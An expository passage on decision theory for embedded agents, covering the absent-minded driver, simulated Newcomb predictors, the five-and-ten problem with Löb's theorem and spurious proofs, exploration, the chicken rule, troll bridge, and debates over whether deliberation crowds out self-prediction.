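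Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) were not persuaded. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead a driver to believe that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later, in circumstances he can't distinguish from his current ones. This is the evidential objection to causal reasoning, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) classifies the one-exit calculation as causal. A driver whose policy is always to exit knows that he is at the first exit. If he reasons causally, he expects that if he continues now, he will exit at the next one and get home, for a payoff of 4. If he takes continuing as evidence that he will continue again, he expects to end up at the motel, for a payoff of 1.

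A driver who treats his choice as settling both exits can also keep to the plan, but he has to count each trip once, however many exits he passes on it, and let his beliefs change with the policy he is considering. His calculation is then the same as the one he made at the bar, and he gets 2/3.

A driver who mixes the two approaches can lose money. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a trip has one exit or two, and the driver always continues. If he counts trips, he gives the one-exit trip a probability of 1/2 at any exit he reaches. He will then accept a bet that wins \$1.10 on a one-exit trip and loses \$1 on a two-exit trip. But if someone offers the bet at every exit, he will accept it twice on the longer trip and lose \$2, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet like this to argue against counting trips. Only a driver who evaluates each acceptance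 separately loses money this way, because one who realises that accepting once means accepting every time will turn the bet down.

Holding other choices fixed can also leave an agent with an inferior policy. Suppose a forgetful agent goes left or right twice, and gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 otherwise. If it expects to go left at the other turn, going left now is best, so it can settle on a policy worth 1 when another is worth 2. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best advance policy always passes the test of whether each choice is best given the others, but inferior policies can pass it too. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that an absent-minded agent can coordinate its choices only at the planning stage. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, finds that even the best advance policy can fail the test in a less tidy model of what the driver knows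 at each exit.

The one-choice-at-a-time approach has practical uses. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies it, with matching beliefs, in algorithms for large decision problems with forgetful agents. A team whose members can't communicate is formally a forgetful agent, because each member acts without knowing what the others have seen.

### Treating a predictor as lost memory

An environment that responds to the agent's policy can sometimes be redescribed as one in which the agent has forgotten where it is. Suppose Newcomb's predictor predicts by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real agent. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If a causal agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and cares about what the real agent receives, even it will value one-boxing \$499,500 more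 than two-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and copies the result. As with the driver, the agent can count choices or count whole runs of the problem. A heads run and a tails run together contain three choices, one of them simulated, so counting choices gives a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation, while counting runs gives 1/4.

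With \$1,000 in the transparent box, a causal agent one-boxes whether it counts choices or runs. With \$400,000 in the box, the two methods disagree. In advance, a policy of one-boxing is worth \$750,000 and a policy of two-boxing \$650,000. An agent that counts choices sees a one-third chance that one-boxing causes a gain of \$1 million and a two-thirds chance that it gives up \$400,000, so it one-boxes. An agent that counts runs puts those chances at one-quarter and three-quarters, so it two-boxes.

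Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of the first kind can be generalised to any predictor whose behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. A causal agent can then always settle on any of the best advance policies, though it may also be able to settle on worse ones. The method fails for some predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly, such as one that fills the box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is above some threshold. For certain problems with abrupt changes, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation allow a causal agent to settle on the best advance policy.

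## What goes wrong when the agent is certain what it will do

The driver who always exits faces a problem that doesn't depend on his poor memory. If he knows he always exits, he gives continuing a probability of zero, so the expected utility of continuing is undefined.

The trouble is in the definition of conditional expectation. As a fraction, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a] = \frac{\sum_{\omega} \rho(\omega)\,U(\omega)}{\rho(h)\,\rho(a \mid h)},$$

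where $\omega$ runs over the complete histories that begin with $h$ and then $a$. If $\rho(a \mid h) = 0$, the denominator is zero. Each of those histories also has probability zero, so the fraction is 0/0. This doesn't mean that the action is worth nothing. It has no value at all, high or low.

A deterministic agent that knows its own policy therefore has a defined expected utility only for the action it will take. If it ignored the actions whose expected utility is undefined, it would have no alternatives to compare and would take that action, however bad it was.

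An agent can get into this position without studying its own habits. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a probability distribution in the standard theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own program also knows what the program will output. An agent with limited powers of reasoning may work out the same thing more slowly. (Philosophers dispute whether a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own acts at all.)

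Dualistic agents avoid this problem because their environment model covers every action, including those the agent never takes. An embedded agent computes $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ by dividing the joint probability of $a$ and $e$ given $h$ by the probability of $a$ given $h$, so the result is undefined wherever its self-model gives $a$ probability zero. Any values can be assigned there without changing the joint distribution, because they are multiplied by zero.

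In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein use a deterministic program in a deterministic world to illustrate the problem. The program will select exactly one action. For every other action, the sentence "the agent takes action $a$" is false, and a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives it probability zero. Conditioning then can't identify the best action, even though the description leaves nothing out.

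### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the five. Then $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, \text{five}] = 5$, and its beliefs do not constrain $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, \text{ten}]$.

If the agent fills the gap with 10, the decision rule selects the ten, and the agent's belief that it would take the five turns out to be false. If it fills the gap with 0, the rule selects the five, and the agent receives \$5, as it expected. Repeating the choice would give it no evidence against the 0, because the 0 is a prediction about taking the ten, which it never does.

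Certainty about taking the ten is also self-confirming, as long as the agent values the five at less than 10. *Embedded Agency* notes that a person who knows he will take the ten might believe something absurd about taking the five, such as that he would have to be blind to do it. The belief is harmless because he still takes the ten. An agent that is certain it will take the five loses \$5 every time because it holds the same kind of absurd belief about the ten.

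The objection that nobody would value a ten-dollar bill at 0 relies on the agent knowing that whoever takes the bill gets \$10, whatever else is true of them. A dualistic agent knows this because it starts with a function from actions to outcomes. An embedded agent has to work out that function from what it knows about a world that contains the agent, and it can get the function wrong even with complete knowledge of that world.

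### Löb's theorem

*Embedded Agency* shows this with two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program pays 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if it outputs 5. The agent's program spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

$$(\text{output} = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\text{ and }\; (\text{output} = 10 \rightarrow U = y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

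If the search is long enough, it always finds a proof with $x > y$ and the agent outputs 5, even though the true payoffs are 5 and 10.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The notation $\Box P$ means "the system proves $P$". Löb's theorem is that if the system proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then it proves $P$.

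By Löb's theorem, a system proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only when it also proves $P$, even though $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means only that $P$ is true if the system can prove it.

The derivation uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and is equivalent to $\Box L \rightarrow P$. Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose the system proves $L$. Then it proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$. It can also check its own proof of $L$, so it proves $\Box L$, and from these two it proves $P$. Hence $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
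2. By assumption, $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Putting this together with the first step gives $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
3. But that is $L$. The system has now proved $L$, so it can also prove $\Box L$.
4. From $\Box L$ and $\Box L \rightarrow P$, it proves $P$.

### Why the bad proof goes through

Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, then $U = 5$, and if the agent outputs 10, then $U = 0$". The argument has five steps.

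1. Suppose a proof of $P$ exists. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and outputs 5.
2. The world program then pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not output 10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. This reasoning uses nothing except the two programs, so the agent's own system can carry it out, and it proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
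5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

(The search has a limit, so the first and last steps need a proof short enough to find. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers this when the limit is large.)

Every theorem in this argument is true. The system can also prove "if the agent outputs 10, then $U = 10$" by reading the world program. This would contradict the second half of $P$ only if the agent did output 10, so together they prove that it doesn't, which is correct. The agent's mistake is to treat the second half of $P$ as a forecast of the utility it would get by outputting 10. A conditional with a false "if" part is compatible with any forecast, just as 0/0 is compatible with any value. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of $P$ a "spurious proof". More thinking doesn't help, because the agent goes wrong only if it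 thinks for long enough.

The program does treat the two bills differently, because it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. The agent could instead act on the first proof it finds that gives a utility for each action. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But if we replace the world program with a convoluted one that pays exactly the same amounts, the correct proof has to be longer to cover the complications. The spurious proof gets only slightly longer, so the agent may find it first.

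### Giving every action some probability

The simplest repair for the undefined values is to forbid zeros. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's beliefs to be "action-positive", which means that

$$\rho(a \mid s, h) > 0$$

for every action, in every hidden state, after every history that is possible in that state. The expert in the story of the prize and the frog violates the condition, because he never opens the wrong box.

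The drawback is that the agent has false beliefs about itself, since its self-model gives every action a nonzero probability even though its policy is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but assume that the beliefs are still accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, because they are studying faulty planning rather than faulty models.

Meulemans and colleagues require a weaker condition, which they call a grain of uncertainty. The agent's mixture must give every history positive probability, but the individual hypotheses in it need not. They need this condition because their agent optimises over all policies, including those that lead to histories the agent would never produce. It is easy to meet by adding one hypothesis in which all actions and percepts are uniformly random.

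An example shows how little this guarantees. Let an agent face the five-and-ten problem again and again, with a payment of 0, 1, 5 or 10 as its percept. It gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that it always takes the five and receives 5, and weight 0.01 to the hypothesis that every action and every payment is uniformly random. Now it considers taking the ten. That action has probability 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so

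$$w(\text{random} \mid \text{ten}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

If the agent took the ten, it would conclude that it lives in a random world, where the average payment is 4. It values the five at about 4.995, so it takes the five. Planning further ahead makes no difference. After one ten, the probability of the first hypothesis would stay at zero, so the agent would expect an average payment of 4 at every later step too.

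This agent also has a grain of truth, since it does always take the five and receive 5. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this condition the agent's predictions converge to the truth and its self-model converges to its real policy, and both happen here. But their theorem covers only the outcomes of actions the agent actually takes. The agent becomes more and more certain that it will take the five, and it still values the ten at 4.

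A broader mixture would include hypotheses in which the agent sometimes takes the ten and receives 10. The agent would take the ten if these hypotheses had enough weight, but the grain of uncertainty doesn't give them that much.

### Defined but unrepresentative

The agent in that example has an expected utility for every action, but it is misled because it can imagine taking the ten only in cases where something has gone badly wrong in the world. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* distinguishes this fault from the undefined conditional. In its example, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has good reason to think it is damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so conditioning might rank the inferior action first.

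Some numbers show what the calculation depends on. Going left is worth 5. Going right is worth 10 to a working agent, but −10 to a damaged one, which will blunder afterwards. Cosmic rays damage one agent in a million, and a damaged agent goes right half the time. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a working agent goes right. Then, to a very good approximation,

$$\rho(\text{damaged} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{0.0000005}{0.0000005 + \delta}.$$

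If $\delta = 0$, the probability of damage given that the agent goes right is 1, so going right is worth −10 and the agent goes left. Making cosmic rays rarer changes nothing, because the agent still has no other explanation for going right. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the probability of damage is 1/3 and going right is worth about 3.3, which is still too low for the agent to choose it. If $\delta$ is one in ten thousand, going right is worth 9.9.

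The reasoning is circular when $\delta = 0$. Going right looks like a symptom of damage because working agents never do it, and they never do it because it looks like a symptom of damage. Action-positivity rules out $\delta = 0$ but allows a $\delta$ of one in a trillion, which is hardly better. The agent gets sensible values only if working agents go right often enough compared with damaged ones, and action-positivity does not ensure this.

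### Trembles taken to a limit

Game theorists evaluate choices that never occur by supposing that a player's hand trembles, so that each action happens with some tiny probability $\delta$, and calculating what happens as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. The agent never actually trembles, so it loses nothing. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with a correct model of the payments finds that taking the ten is worth 10 for every positive $\delta$, and therefore also in the limit.

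The limit can depend on how the trembles differ between hidden states. For example, after the dull thud, the walker at the plank bridge gives a probability of 0.4 to the planks being firm. Crossing is worth 10 on firm planks and 0 on rotten ones, and the detour is worth 5. Suppose the walker is sure it won't cross.

| Tremble if firm | Tremble if rotten | Probability of firm, in the limit | Value of crossing |
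|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | $\delta$ | 0.4 | 4 |
| $2\delta$ | $\delta$ | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| $\delta$ | $\delta^2$ | 1 | 10 |
| $\delta^2$ | $\delta$ | 0 | 0 |

The trembles decide whether the walker should cross, and since they never happen, experience can't correct them.

If trembles are equally likely in every state, the action is no evidence about the state, so the agent ends up with the causal value. A designer who insists on equal trembles therefore takes the causal side in Newcomb's problem without arguing for it, even though equal trembles look neutral.

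### Exploration

An agent that explores actually trembles, because with probability $\varepsilon$ it ignores its estimates and takes an action at random. If it explores in 2 per cent of rounds and picks each bill half the time, it takes the ten in at least 1 per cent of rounds of the five-and-ten problem. It receives \$10 each time, learns what the ten is worth, and starts taking it deliberately. After that, exploration still makes it take the five in 1 per cent of rounds, which loses it an average of 5 cents per round.

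The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate situation and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* adds that the same unpredictability blocks the spurious proofs, and suggests a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take.

An agent that sometimes tries actions by chance may try a disastrous one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* raises this problem for agents that make many decisions. If one of two actions is fatal and the agent tries it by chance in 1 per cent of rounds, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rounds and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred.

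According to the same page, a larger problem is that the consequences of an exploring agent's action may depend on whether the agent took it because it had the highest expected utility or because the exploration step was active. For example, one route may take more computing time than the other or be harder for others to predict.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the second difference with an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's program. If the agent steals only when exploring, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a one-off theft is worth punishing. The agent then learns that stealing is profitable. But if the agent stole as a regular policy, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy and wouldn't hire it.

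A prisoner's dilemma against an imitator has the same problem. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The imitator can predict the agent's deliberate choice but not its random, exploratory ones. While the agent deliberately cooperates, its occasional exploratory defections earn 3, so defection looks better than cooperation. If it deliberately defects, the imitator does too. Exploratory cooperation then earns 0 and defection earns 1, so the agent's history keeps favoring defection, although deliberate cooperation would have earned 2.

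### Doing what one has proved one won't do

A logic-based agent can protect itself without random actions. Before it compares utilities, it searches for a proof that it will not take some action $a$. If it finds one, it takes $a$ at once. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

If the agent's formal system proves only true sentences, it can't prove that the agent won't take $a$, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking $a$, which would make the theorem false.

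The chicken rule stops the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The system can prove "if the agent outputs 10, then $U = 10$" from the world program. If it could also prove "if the agent outputs 10, then $U = 0$", it could combine the two to prove that the agent doesn't output 10, which the chicken rule excludes. The only provable utility for the ten is the correct one, so the agent takes the ten. An outsider who assumes that the system is sound can prove that the agent will do this, but the agent's own system can't.

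For an agent with probabilities, the corresponding rule is to take any action with $\rho(a \mid h) = 0$, which amounts to treating an undefined value as higher than every defined one. A stricter version also has the agent take actions whose probability is below some small $\varepsilon$, so that it has experience of everything it might do. This version is close to exploration and has the same drawbacks.

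The chicken rule has problems of its own. It keeps the agent ignorant of its own behaviour by ensuring that the agent acts contrary to anything it proves about that behaviour, and it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its program would keep the rule. In its cleanest form, the rule also requires a device that can determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no computer can do.

### Troll bridge

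The troll bridge problem tests both exploration and the chicken rule. In a simple version for an exploring agent, a troll watches a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses while exploring. The agent's utility is 10 if it crosses by choice, −10 if the troll blows up the bridge, and 0 if it stays. The agent explores in 2 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds it is equally likely to cross or stay.

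If the agent's deliberate policy is to stay, it crosses only when it explores, so every crossing it sees ends in an explosion. If its policy is to cross, it crosses deliberately in 98 per cent of rounds and by exploration in another 1 per cent, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{cross}] = \frac{0.98 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10)}{0.99} \approx 9.8.$$

| Deliberate policy | Rounds in which it crosses | Value of crossing | Value of staying | Average per round |
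|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1% | −10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Cross | 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.7 |

Each policy produces evidence that supports continuing it. An agent that starts out optimistic crosses in the first round, will almost certainly receive 10, and has every reason to keep crossing. If the agent starts out pessimistic, it can collect data forever without finding out that it is wrong. Crossing would look worthwhile as soon as its deliberate crossings outnumbered its exploratory ones, but it never crosses deliberately.

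Exploring less doesn't help. If a pessimist explored in one round out of ten thousand, it would cross about once in twenty thousand rounds, and the bridge would still blow up every time it crossed. The value of crossing is −10 for every positive $\varepsilon$, so it is also −10 in the limit, though a deliberate crossing would yield 10.

Letting the agent record which of its crossings were exploratory doesn't solve the problem. The agent would correctly learn that exploratory crossings are worth −10, but under the policy of staying, a deliberate crossing has probability zero, so its value is again undefined. Pooling the two kinds of crossing gives a defined value, but that value comes entirely from exploratory crossings, while the agent is considering a deliberate one.

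*musings on exploration* argues that troll bridge is a poor argument against conditioning with exploration, because a similar problem plausibly applies to almost any agent. This is a fair defence of conditioning against its rivals, since any agent that can learn about an action only by trying it will go wrong if its trials differ from its deliberate choices. But the argument gives no reason to expect that exploration would give the agent correct values for the actions it normally avoids.

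In the version for logic-based agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while its formal system is inconsistent. The chicken rule would make the agent cross only in that case. Let $X$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then $U = -10$".

1. Suppose the system proves $X$ and the agent crosses anyway.
2. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or it also proved a better utility for crossing. In the first case, the system has proved that the agent doesn't cross. In the second, it has proved two different utilities for crossing, and it follows from these that the agent doesn't cross.
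3. But the agent does cross, and the system can prove this too by following the agent's program. The system is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if $X$ is provable, $X$ is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $X$.

The agent stays on its side. This is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own system is consistent. But the argument also works for an agent that assigns probabilities and gives probability 1 to whatever it proves. Such an agent ought to be able to weigh a tiny chance of inconsistency against a gain of 10. Instead it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. It is certain because it treats its own crossing as evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, much as the agent in the cosmic-ray case treats going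 right as evidence of damage.

### Weakening the link from proof to belief

Abram Demski argued that even an agent that learns about mathematics gradually would stop crossing. His argument was about logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market where simple programs bet on them. *passing troll bridge* examines the claim for an exploring agent that gets 1 for crossing safely, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying.

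In the standard market, if there were a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, a trader could make a riskless profit by betting an enormous sum on the proved sentence, driving its price up to 1. The agent would then believe the sentence and stop crossing except when exploring, so the sentence would be true. This gives the implication from proof to truth that Löb's theorem requires. The page concludes that standard logical inductors seem able to settle on staying, and suggests that the same weakness may let them settle on either bill in the five-and-ten problem, depending on the order in which proofs arrive.

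The proposed remedy limits how much a trader can bet at one time. A trader with a large enough starting budget can then keep betting that deliberate crossings succeed, which keeps the expected value of crossing at about 0.505 or higher. The agent would cross even if it saw a proof that the bridge would explode. The Löbian argument fails because a proof would no longer make the agent believe its conclusion.

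This nearly solves the problem, but the argument relies on an unproved conjecture about gambling between a rich player and a poorer one, and on the assumption that proofs about past crossings arrive without bias. The solution also requires someone to set up the right trader in advance. The page calls it "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true solution will drop exploration steps entirely.

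## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Exploration, trembles and the chicken rule all adjust the probabilities an agent gives to its own actions. Wolfgang Spohn, in 1977, and Isaac Levi argued instead that an agent should have no such probabilities while it is choosing. Levi's phrase for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that a choosing agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Even the weak thesis bears on the five-and-ten problem. Levi holds that an action the agent is certain it won't take is not one of its options, so an agent that is certain it will take the five has nothing left to choose.

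Levi applies both theses only to the choice the agent is making now. He lets the agent predict its later choices as it would predict another person's. Professor Procrastinate can therefore assign a probability to writing the review while she decides whether to accept it, but she has to give up that probability when the time comes to write.

### The betting argument

A standard way to measure belief is to offer bets. If a bet pays 10 if it rains, and an agent is equally willing to buy or sell it at a price of 7, then the agent's betting rate for rain is 0.7. On this method, its probability of rain is also 0.7.

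Now apply the method to the agent's own choice. Doing $a$ is worth 10 to the agent and doing $b$ is worth 6. Someone offers it, for 4.90, a bet that pays 5 if it does $a$. It has four combinations to choose from:

| | Do $a$ | Do $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10.10 | 1.10 |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 6 |

The best combination is to take the bet and do $a$. This holds at any price below 5, so the fair price is 5 and the betting rate for $a$ is 1. Levi then argues as follows.

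1. An agent's probability for an event is its betting rate for that event.
2. An agent that is offered a bet on its present choice chooses the bet and the action together, so its betting rate for taking a best action is 1.
3. The agent is therefore certain that it will take a best action.
4. An action that the agent is certain it won't take is not one of its options.
5. So only the best actions are options, and a decision rule has nothing to rule out.
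6. A decision rule has to rule out some options at least some of the time, so an agent that uses one should not give its options probabilities.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, explains that he always meant the argument to be conditional on the first premise. He claims that an agent's probabilities for its options are a "useless epiphenomenon" if it can't use them to calculate expected utilities, not that having them makes the agent incoherent.

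In Spohn's version, whether the agent takes a bet on its own action depends on the size of the gain. Suppose $b$ is worth 4 more than $a$. A bet on $a$ that costs 10 and pays 15 gains 5, enough to make $a$ the better action, so the agent takes the bet and does $a$. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but gains only 2, so the agent refuses it. No single betting rate fits both responses. Spohn also argues more simply that an agent picks the action it likes best however probable that action is, so the probability doesn't affect the choice.

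### What the thesis does to the decision rule

If the strong thesis is right, $\rho(a \mid h)$ is undefined for every available action. An agent that calculates $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a]$ by dividing by $\rho(a \mid h)$ then has no expected utilities to compare, even for the action it ends up taking.

The usual solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929, in a passage quoted in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), that one can have a degree of belief in $q$ given $p$ without having one in $p$, when $p$ is something one can make true or false. A dualistic agent such as AIXI works this way because it models its environment but not itself. The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues does not, because it needs $\rho(a \mid h)$ to update its hypotheses when it acts.

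Even with basic conditional probabilities, the gap spreads to anything the agent's choice is evidence about. For two actions, the probability calculus gives

$$\rho(a \mid h) = \frac{\rho(s \mid h) - \rho(s \mid h, \text{not } a)}{\rho(s \mid h, a) - \rho(s \mid h, \text{not } a)}.$$

In the toxoplasmosis problem, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to having the parasite, 0.8 to having it if it pets the kitten, and 0.2 to having it if it doesn't. These three probabilities imply that its probability of petting the kitten is $(0.5 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.5$. To obey the strong thesis, the agent has to drop one of the three.

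An evidential agent can drop the 0.5, because its calculation uses only the other two. A causal agent needs the 0.5 to get its values of −4 and −5. Hájek makes this point about causal decision theory in general in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Without it, the causal agent can still see that petting is better by 1 with or without the parasite, but it would have no way to choose in a problem where neither action is better in every state. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to use the thesis against evidential reasoning alone. Levi himself rejects both theories, at least in the forms that give probabilities to acts.

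### Whether a bet on one's own choice measures belief

Rabinowicz objects to the second premise because an agent may want to take the bet and do $a$ together without wanting the bet on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Likewise, an agent that isn't sure it will do $a$ has reason not to pay 5 for a chance of getting 5 back.

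Levi replies that the agent controls both halves of the combination, so such a doubt cannot arise in the example. He seems right, but the agent's control makes the first premise harder to believe. The agent would pay up to 5 because it can make itself win. It would pay the same whether it had done $a$ on every previous occasion or on none, so we can infer what it prefers from the price, but very little about what it expected to do.

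Rabinowicz, too, thinks the main fault lies in the first premise. Offering the agent a bet gives it a new reason to act, and so changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. James Joyce agrees in a 2002 reply to Levi, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The encyclopedia compares such a bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is in. Hájek is confident each evening that he will fall asleep, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

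Rabinowicz designs a bet without this defect. The agent agrees to a price before it knows whether it must buy or sell the bet, with no idea which is more likely. Suppose the bet pays 10 if the agent does $a$, and its probability of doing $a$ is 0.7. At a price of 7, buying and selling are both worth 0, so it can agree. At a price of 6, buying is worth 1 and selling −1, so an agent that guards against the worse case refuses. The price it accepts reveals its probability without giving it a motive to do $a$ or avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the bet shows only that the probability could in principle be linked to betting.

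Hájek attacks several other steps. A rational agent need not be certain that it is rational. An action can be available, in the sense that the agent is able to do it, even if the agent is sure it won't. If two options tie, the decision rule permits both, and the agent still has a real choice to make. The most damaging objection is that an agent can be certain it will take a best action without yet knowing which action that is, since finding out is the purpose of deliberating. While it is still calculating, it may not have ruled out any particular action, so the fifth step of Levi's argument doesn't follow from the third and fourth.

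Spohn's argument that an agent's probabilities for its own choices serve no purpose is harder to dismiss. Rabinowicz answers that the agent can use them to save effort, by giving less thought to options it is unlikely to take. He also asks why the agent should discard a harmless probability when starting to deliberate provides no new evidence against it.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce thinks that a deliberating agent has beliefs about its own acts and that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. He follows David Velleman in treating intentions as a special kind of belief. Someone who decides on the red wine believes that she will order it, and the belief is true because it leads her to order it. If she regards herself as free, this belief need not match her earlier evidence about what she usually orders, because her decision is new evidence that she has before anyone else does.

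In the five-and-ten problem, an agent's certainty that it will take a particular bill could make that belief true, whichever bill it is. The agent therefore can't use truth to choose between the two beliefs, but it can use expected utility. Consistent with this, Joyce holds that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning.

Levi could also accept the restriction, so it is less clear what he and Joyce disagree about. Liu and Price argue that the disagreement is largely over words, because Joyce counts as beliefs what Ramsey and Levi would call intentions.

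Liu and Price develop their own view in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). Hájek had objected that an agent's probabilities would vanish when it began deliberating and reappear when it finished, without any evidence to justify either change. Liu and Price compare this to an airport arrivals board that shows no arrival time for a few seconds while its flaps spin to update. Nobody finds this mysterious. Similarly, a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it has no settled opinion while she thinks over new evidence.

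This deals with the complaint about gaps, but a designer could fill such a gap by storing the old number until the new one is ready. Liu and Price therefore offer a deeper reason, which they take from Richard Moran. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I consider the weather and not my own psychology. Similarly, if a hotel owner asks a guest whether she expects to order toast today, she considers whether to have it and can answer only by deciding. On this view, she can know what she will do, but she learns it by deciding, not by studying evidence about herself.

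*Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends a similar separation with an example. Neuroscientists have put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk from what they tell her, but predicting it is not deciding to take it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) accepts that the case against self-prediction has some merit but concludes that it doesn't justify a complete ban.

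Part of the remaining dispute is whether the agent must have no prediction of its choice or may have one as long as it doesn't use it. Katia Vavova states the thesis as a ban on taking such predictions into account, while Hájek states it as a ban on having them. A formal agent can easily have a prediction without using it. The ideal agent of Meulemans and colleagues, for example, stores a probability for each of its actions but ignores these probabilities when it plans. Hájek would say that it has predicted its choice, and Liu and Price might say that only one of its components has, but the agent would act the same way on either description.

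### The tickle defence

An agent's knowledge of its own inclinations can change what its action is evidence for. Ellery Eells used this in the early 1980s to defend evidential decision theory. He argued that a hidden cause usually affects an action through the agent's desires, and that an agent can notice its desires before it acts. The act then gives the agent no further evidence about the hidden cause. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the agent feels the urge to act as a kind of tickle.

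In the toxoplasmosis problem, suppose that the parasite affects petting only by causing an urge to pet. Infected agents feel the urge with probability 0.9 and healthy agents with probability 0.1. Agents with the urge pet the kitten with probability 0.875, and agents without it with probability 0.125, whether or not they are infected. These figures reproduce the original probabilities of petting, which are $0.9 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.125 = 0.8$ for an infected agent and 0.2 for a healthy one.

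An agent that feels the urge now has that percept in its history, and gives the parasite a probability of 0.9. Conditioning on petting as well gives

$$\rho(\text{parasite} \mid \text{urge}, \text{pet}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.875}{0.9 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.875} = 0.9.$$

The 0.875 cancels, and so does the 0.125 for not petting.

| What the agent has observed | Probability of parasite | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
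|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 if it pets, 0.2 if not | −7 | −2 |
| An urge | 0.9 | −8 | −9 |
| No urge | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |

Once the agent has checked whether it has the urge, petting has an expected utility 1 higher than not petting, whatever the agent found. The evidential agent therefore pets, as the causal agent does.

The defence fails if the parasite also affects the choice in some way the agent can't feel. Suppose that among agents with the urge, infected ones pet with probability 0.9 and healthy ones with probability 0.5. The probability of the parasite is then 0.94 if the agent pets and 0.64 if it doesn't. The expected utility of petting is about −8.4 and that of not petting about −6.4, so the evidential agent again refuses to pet. With these utilities, it pets only if the probability of the parasite is less than 0.1 higher given petting than given not petting.

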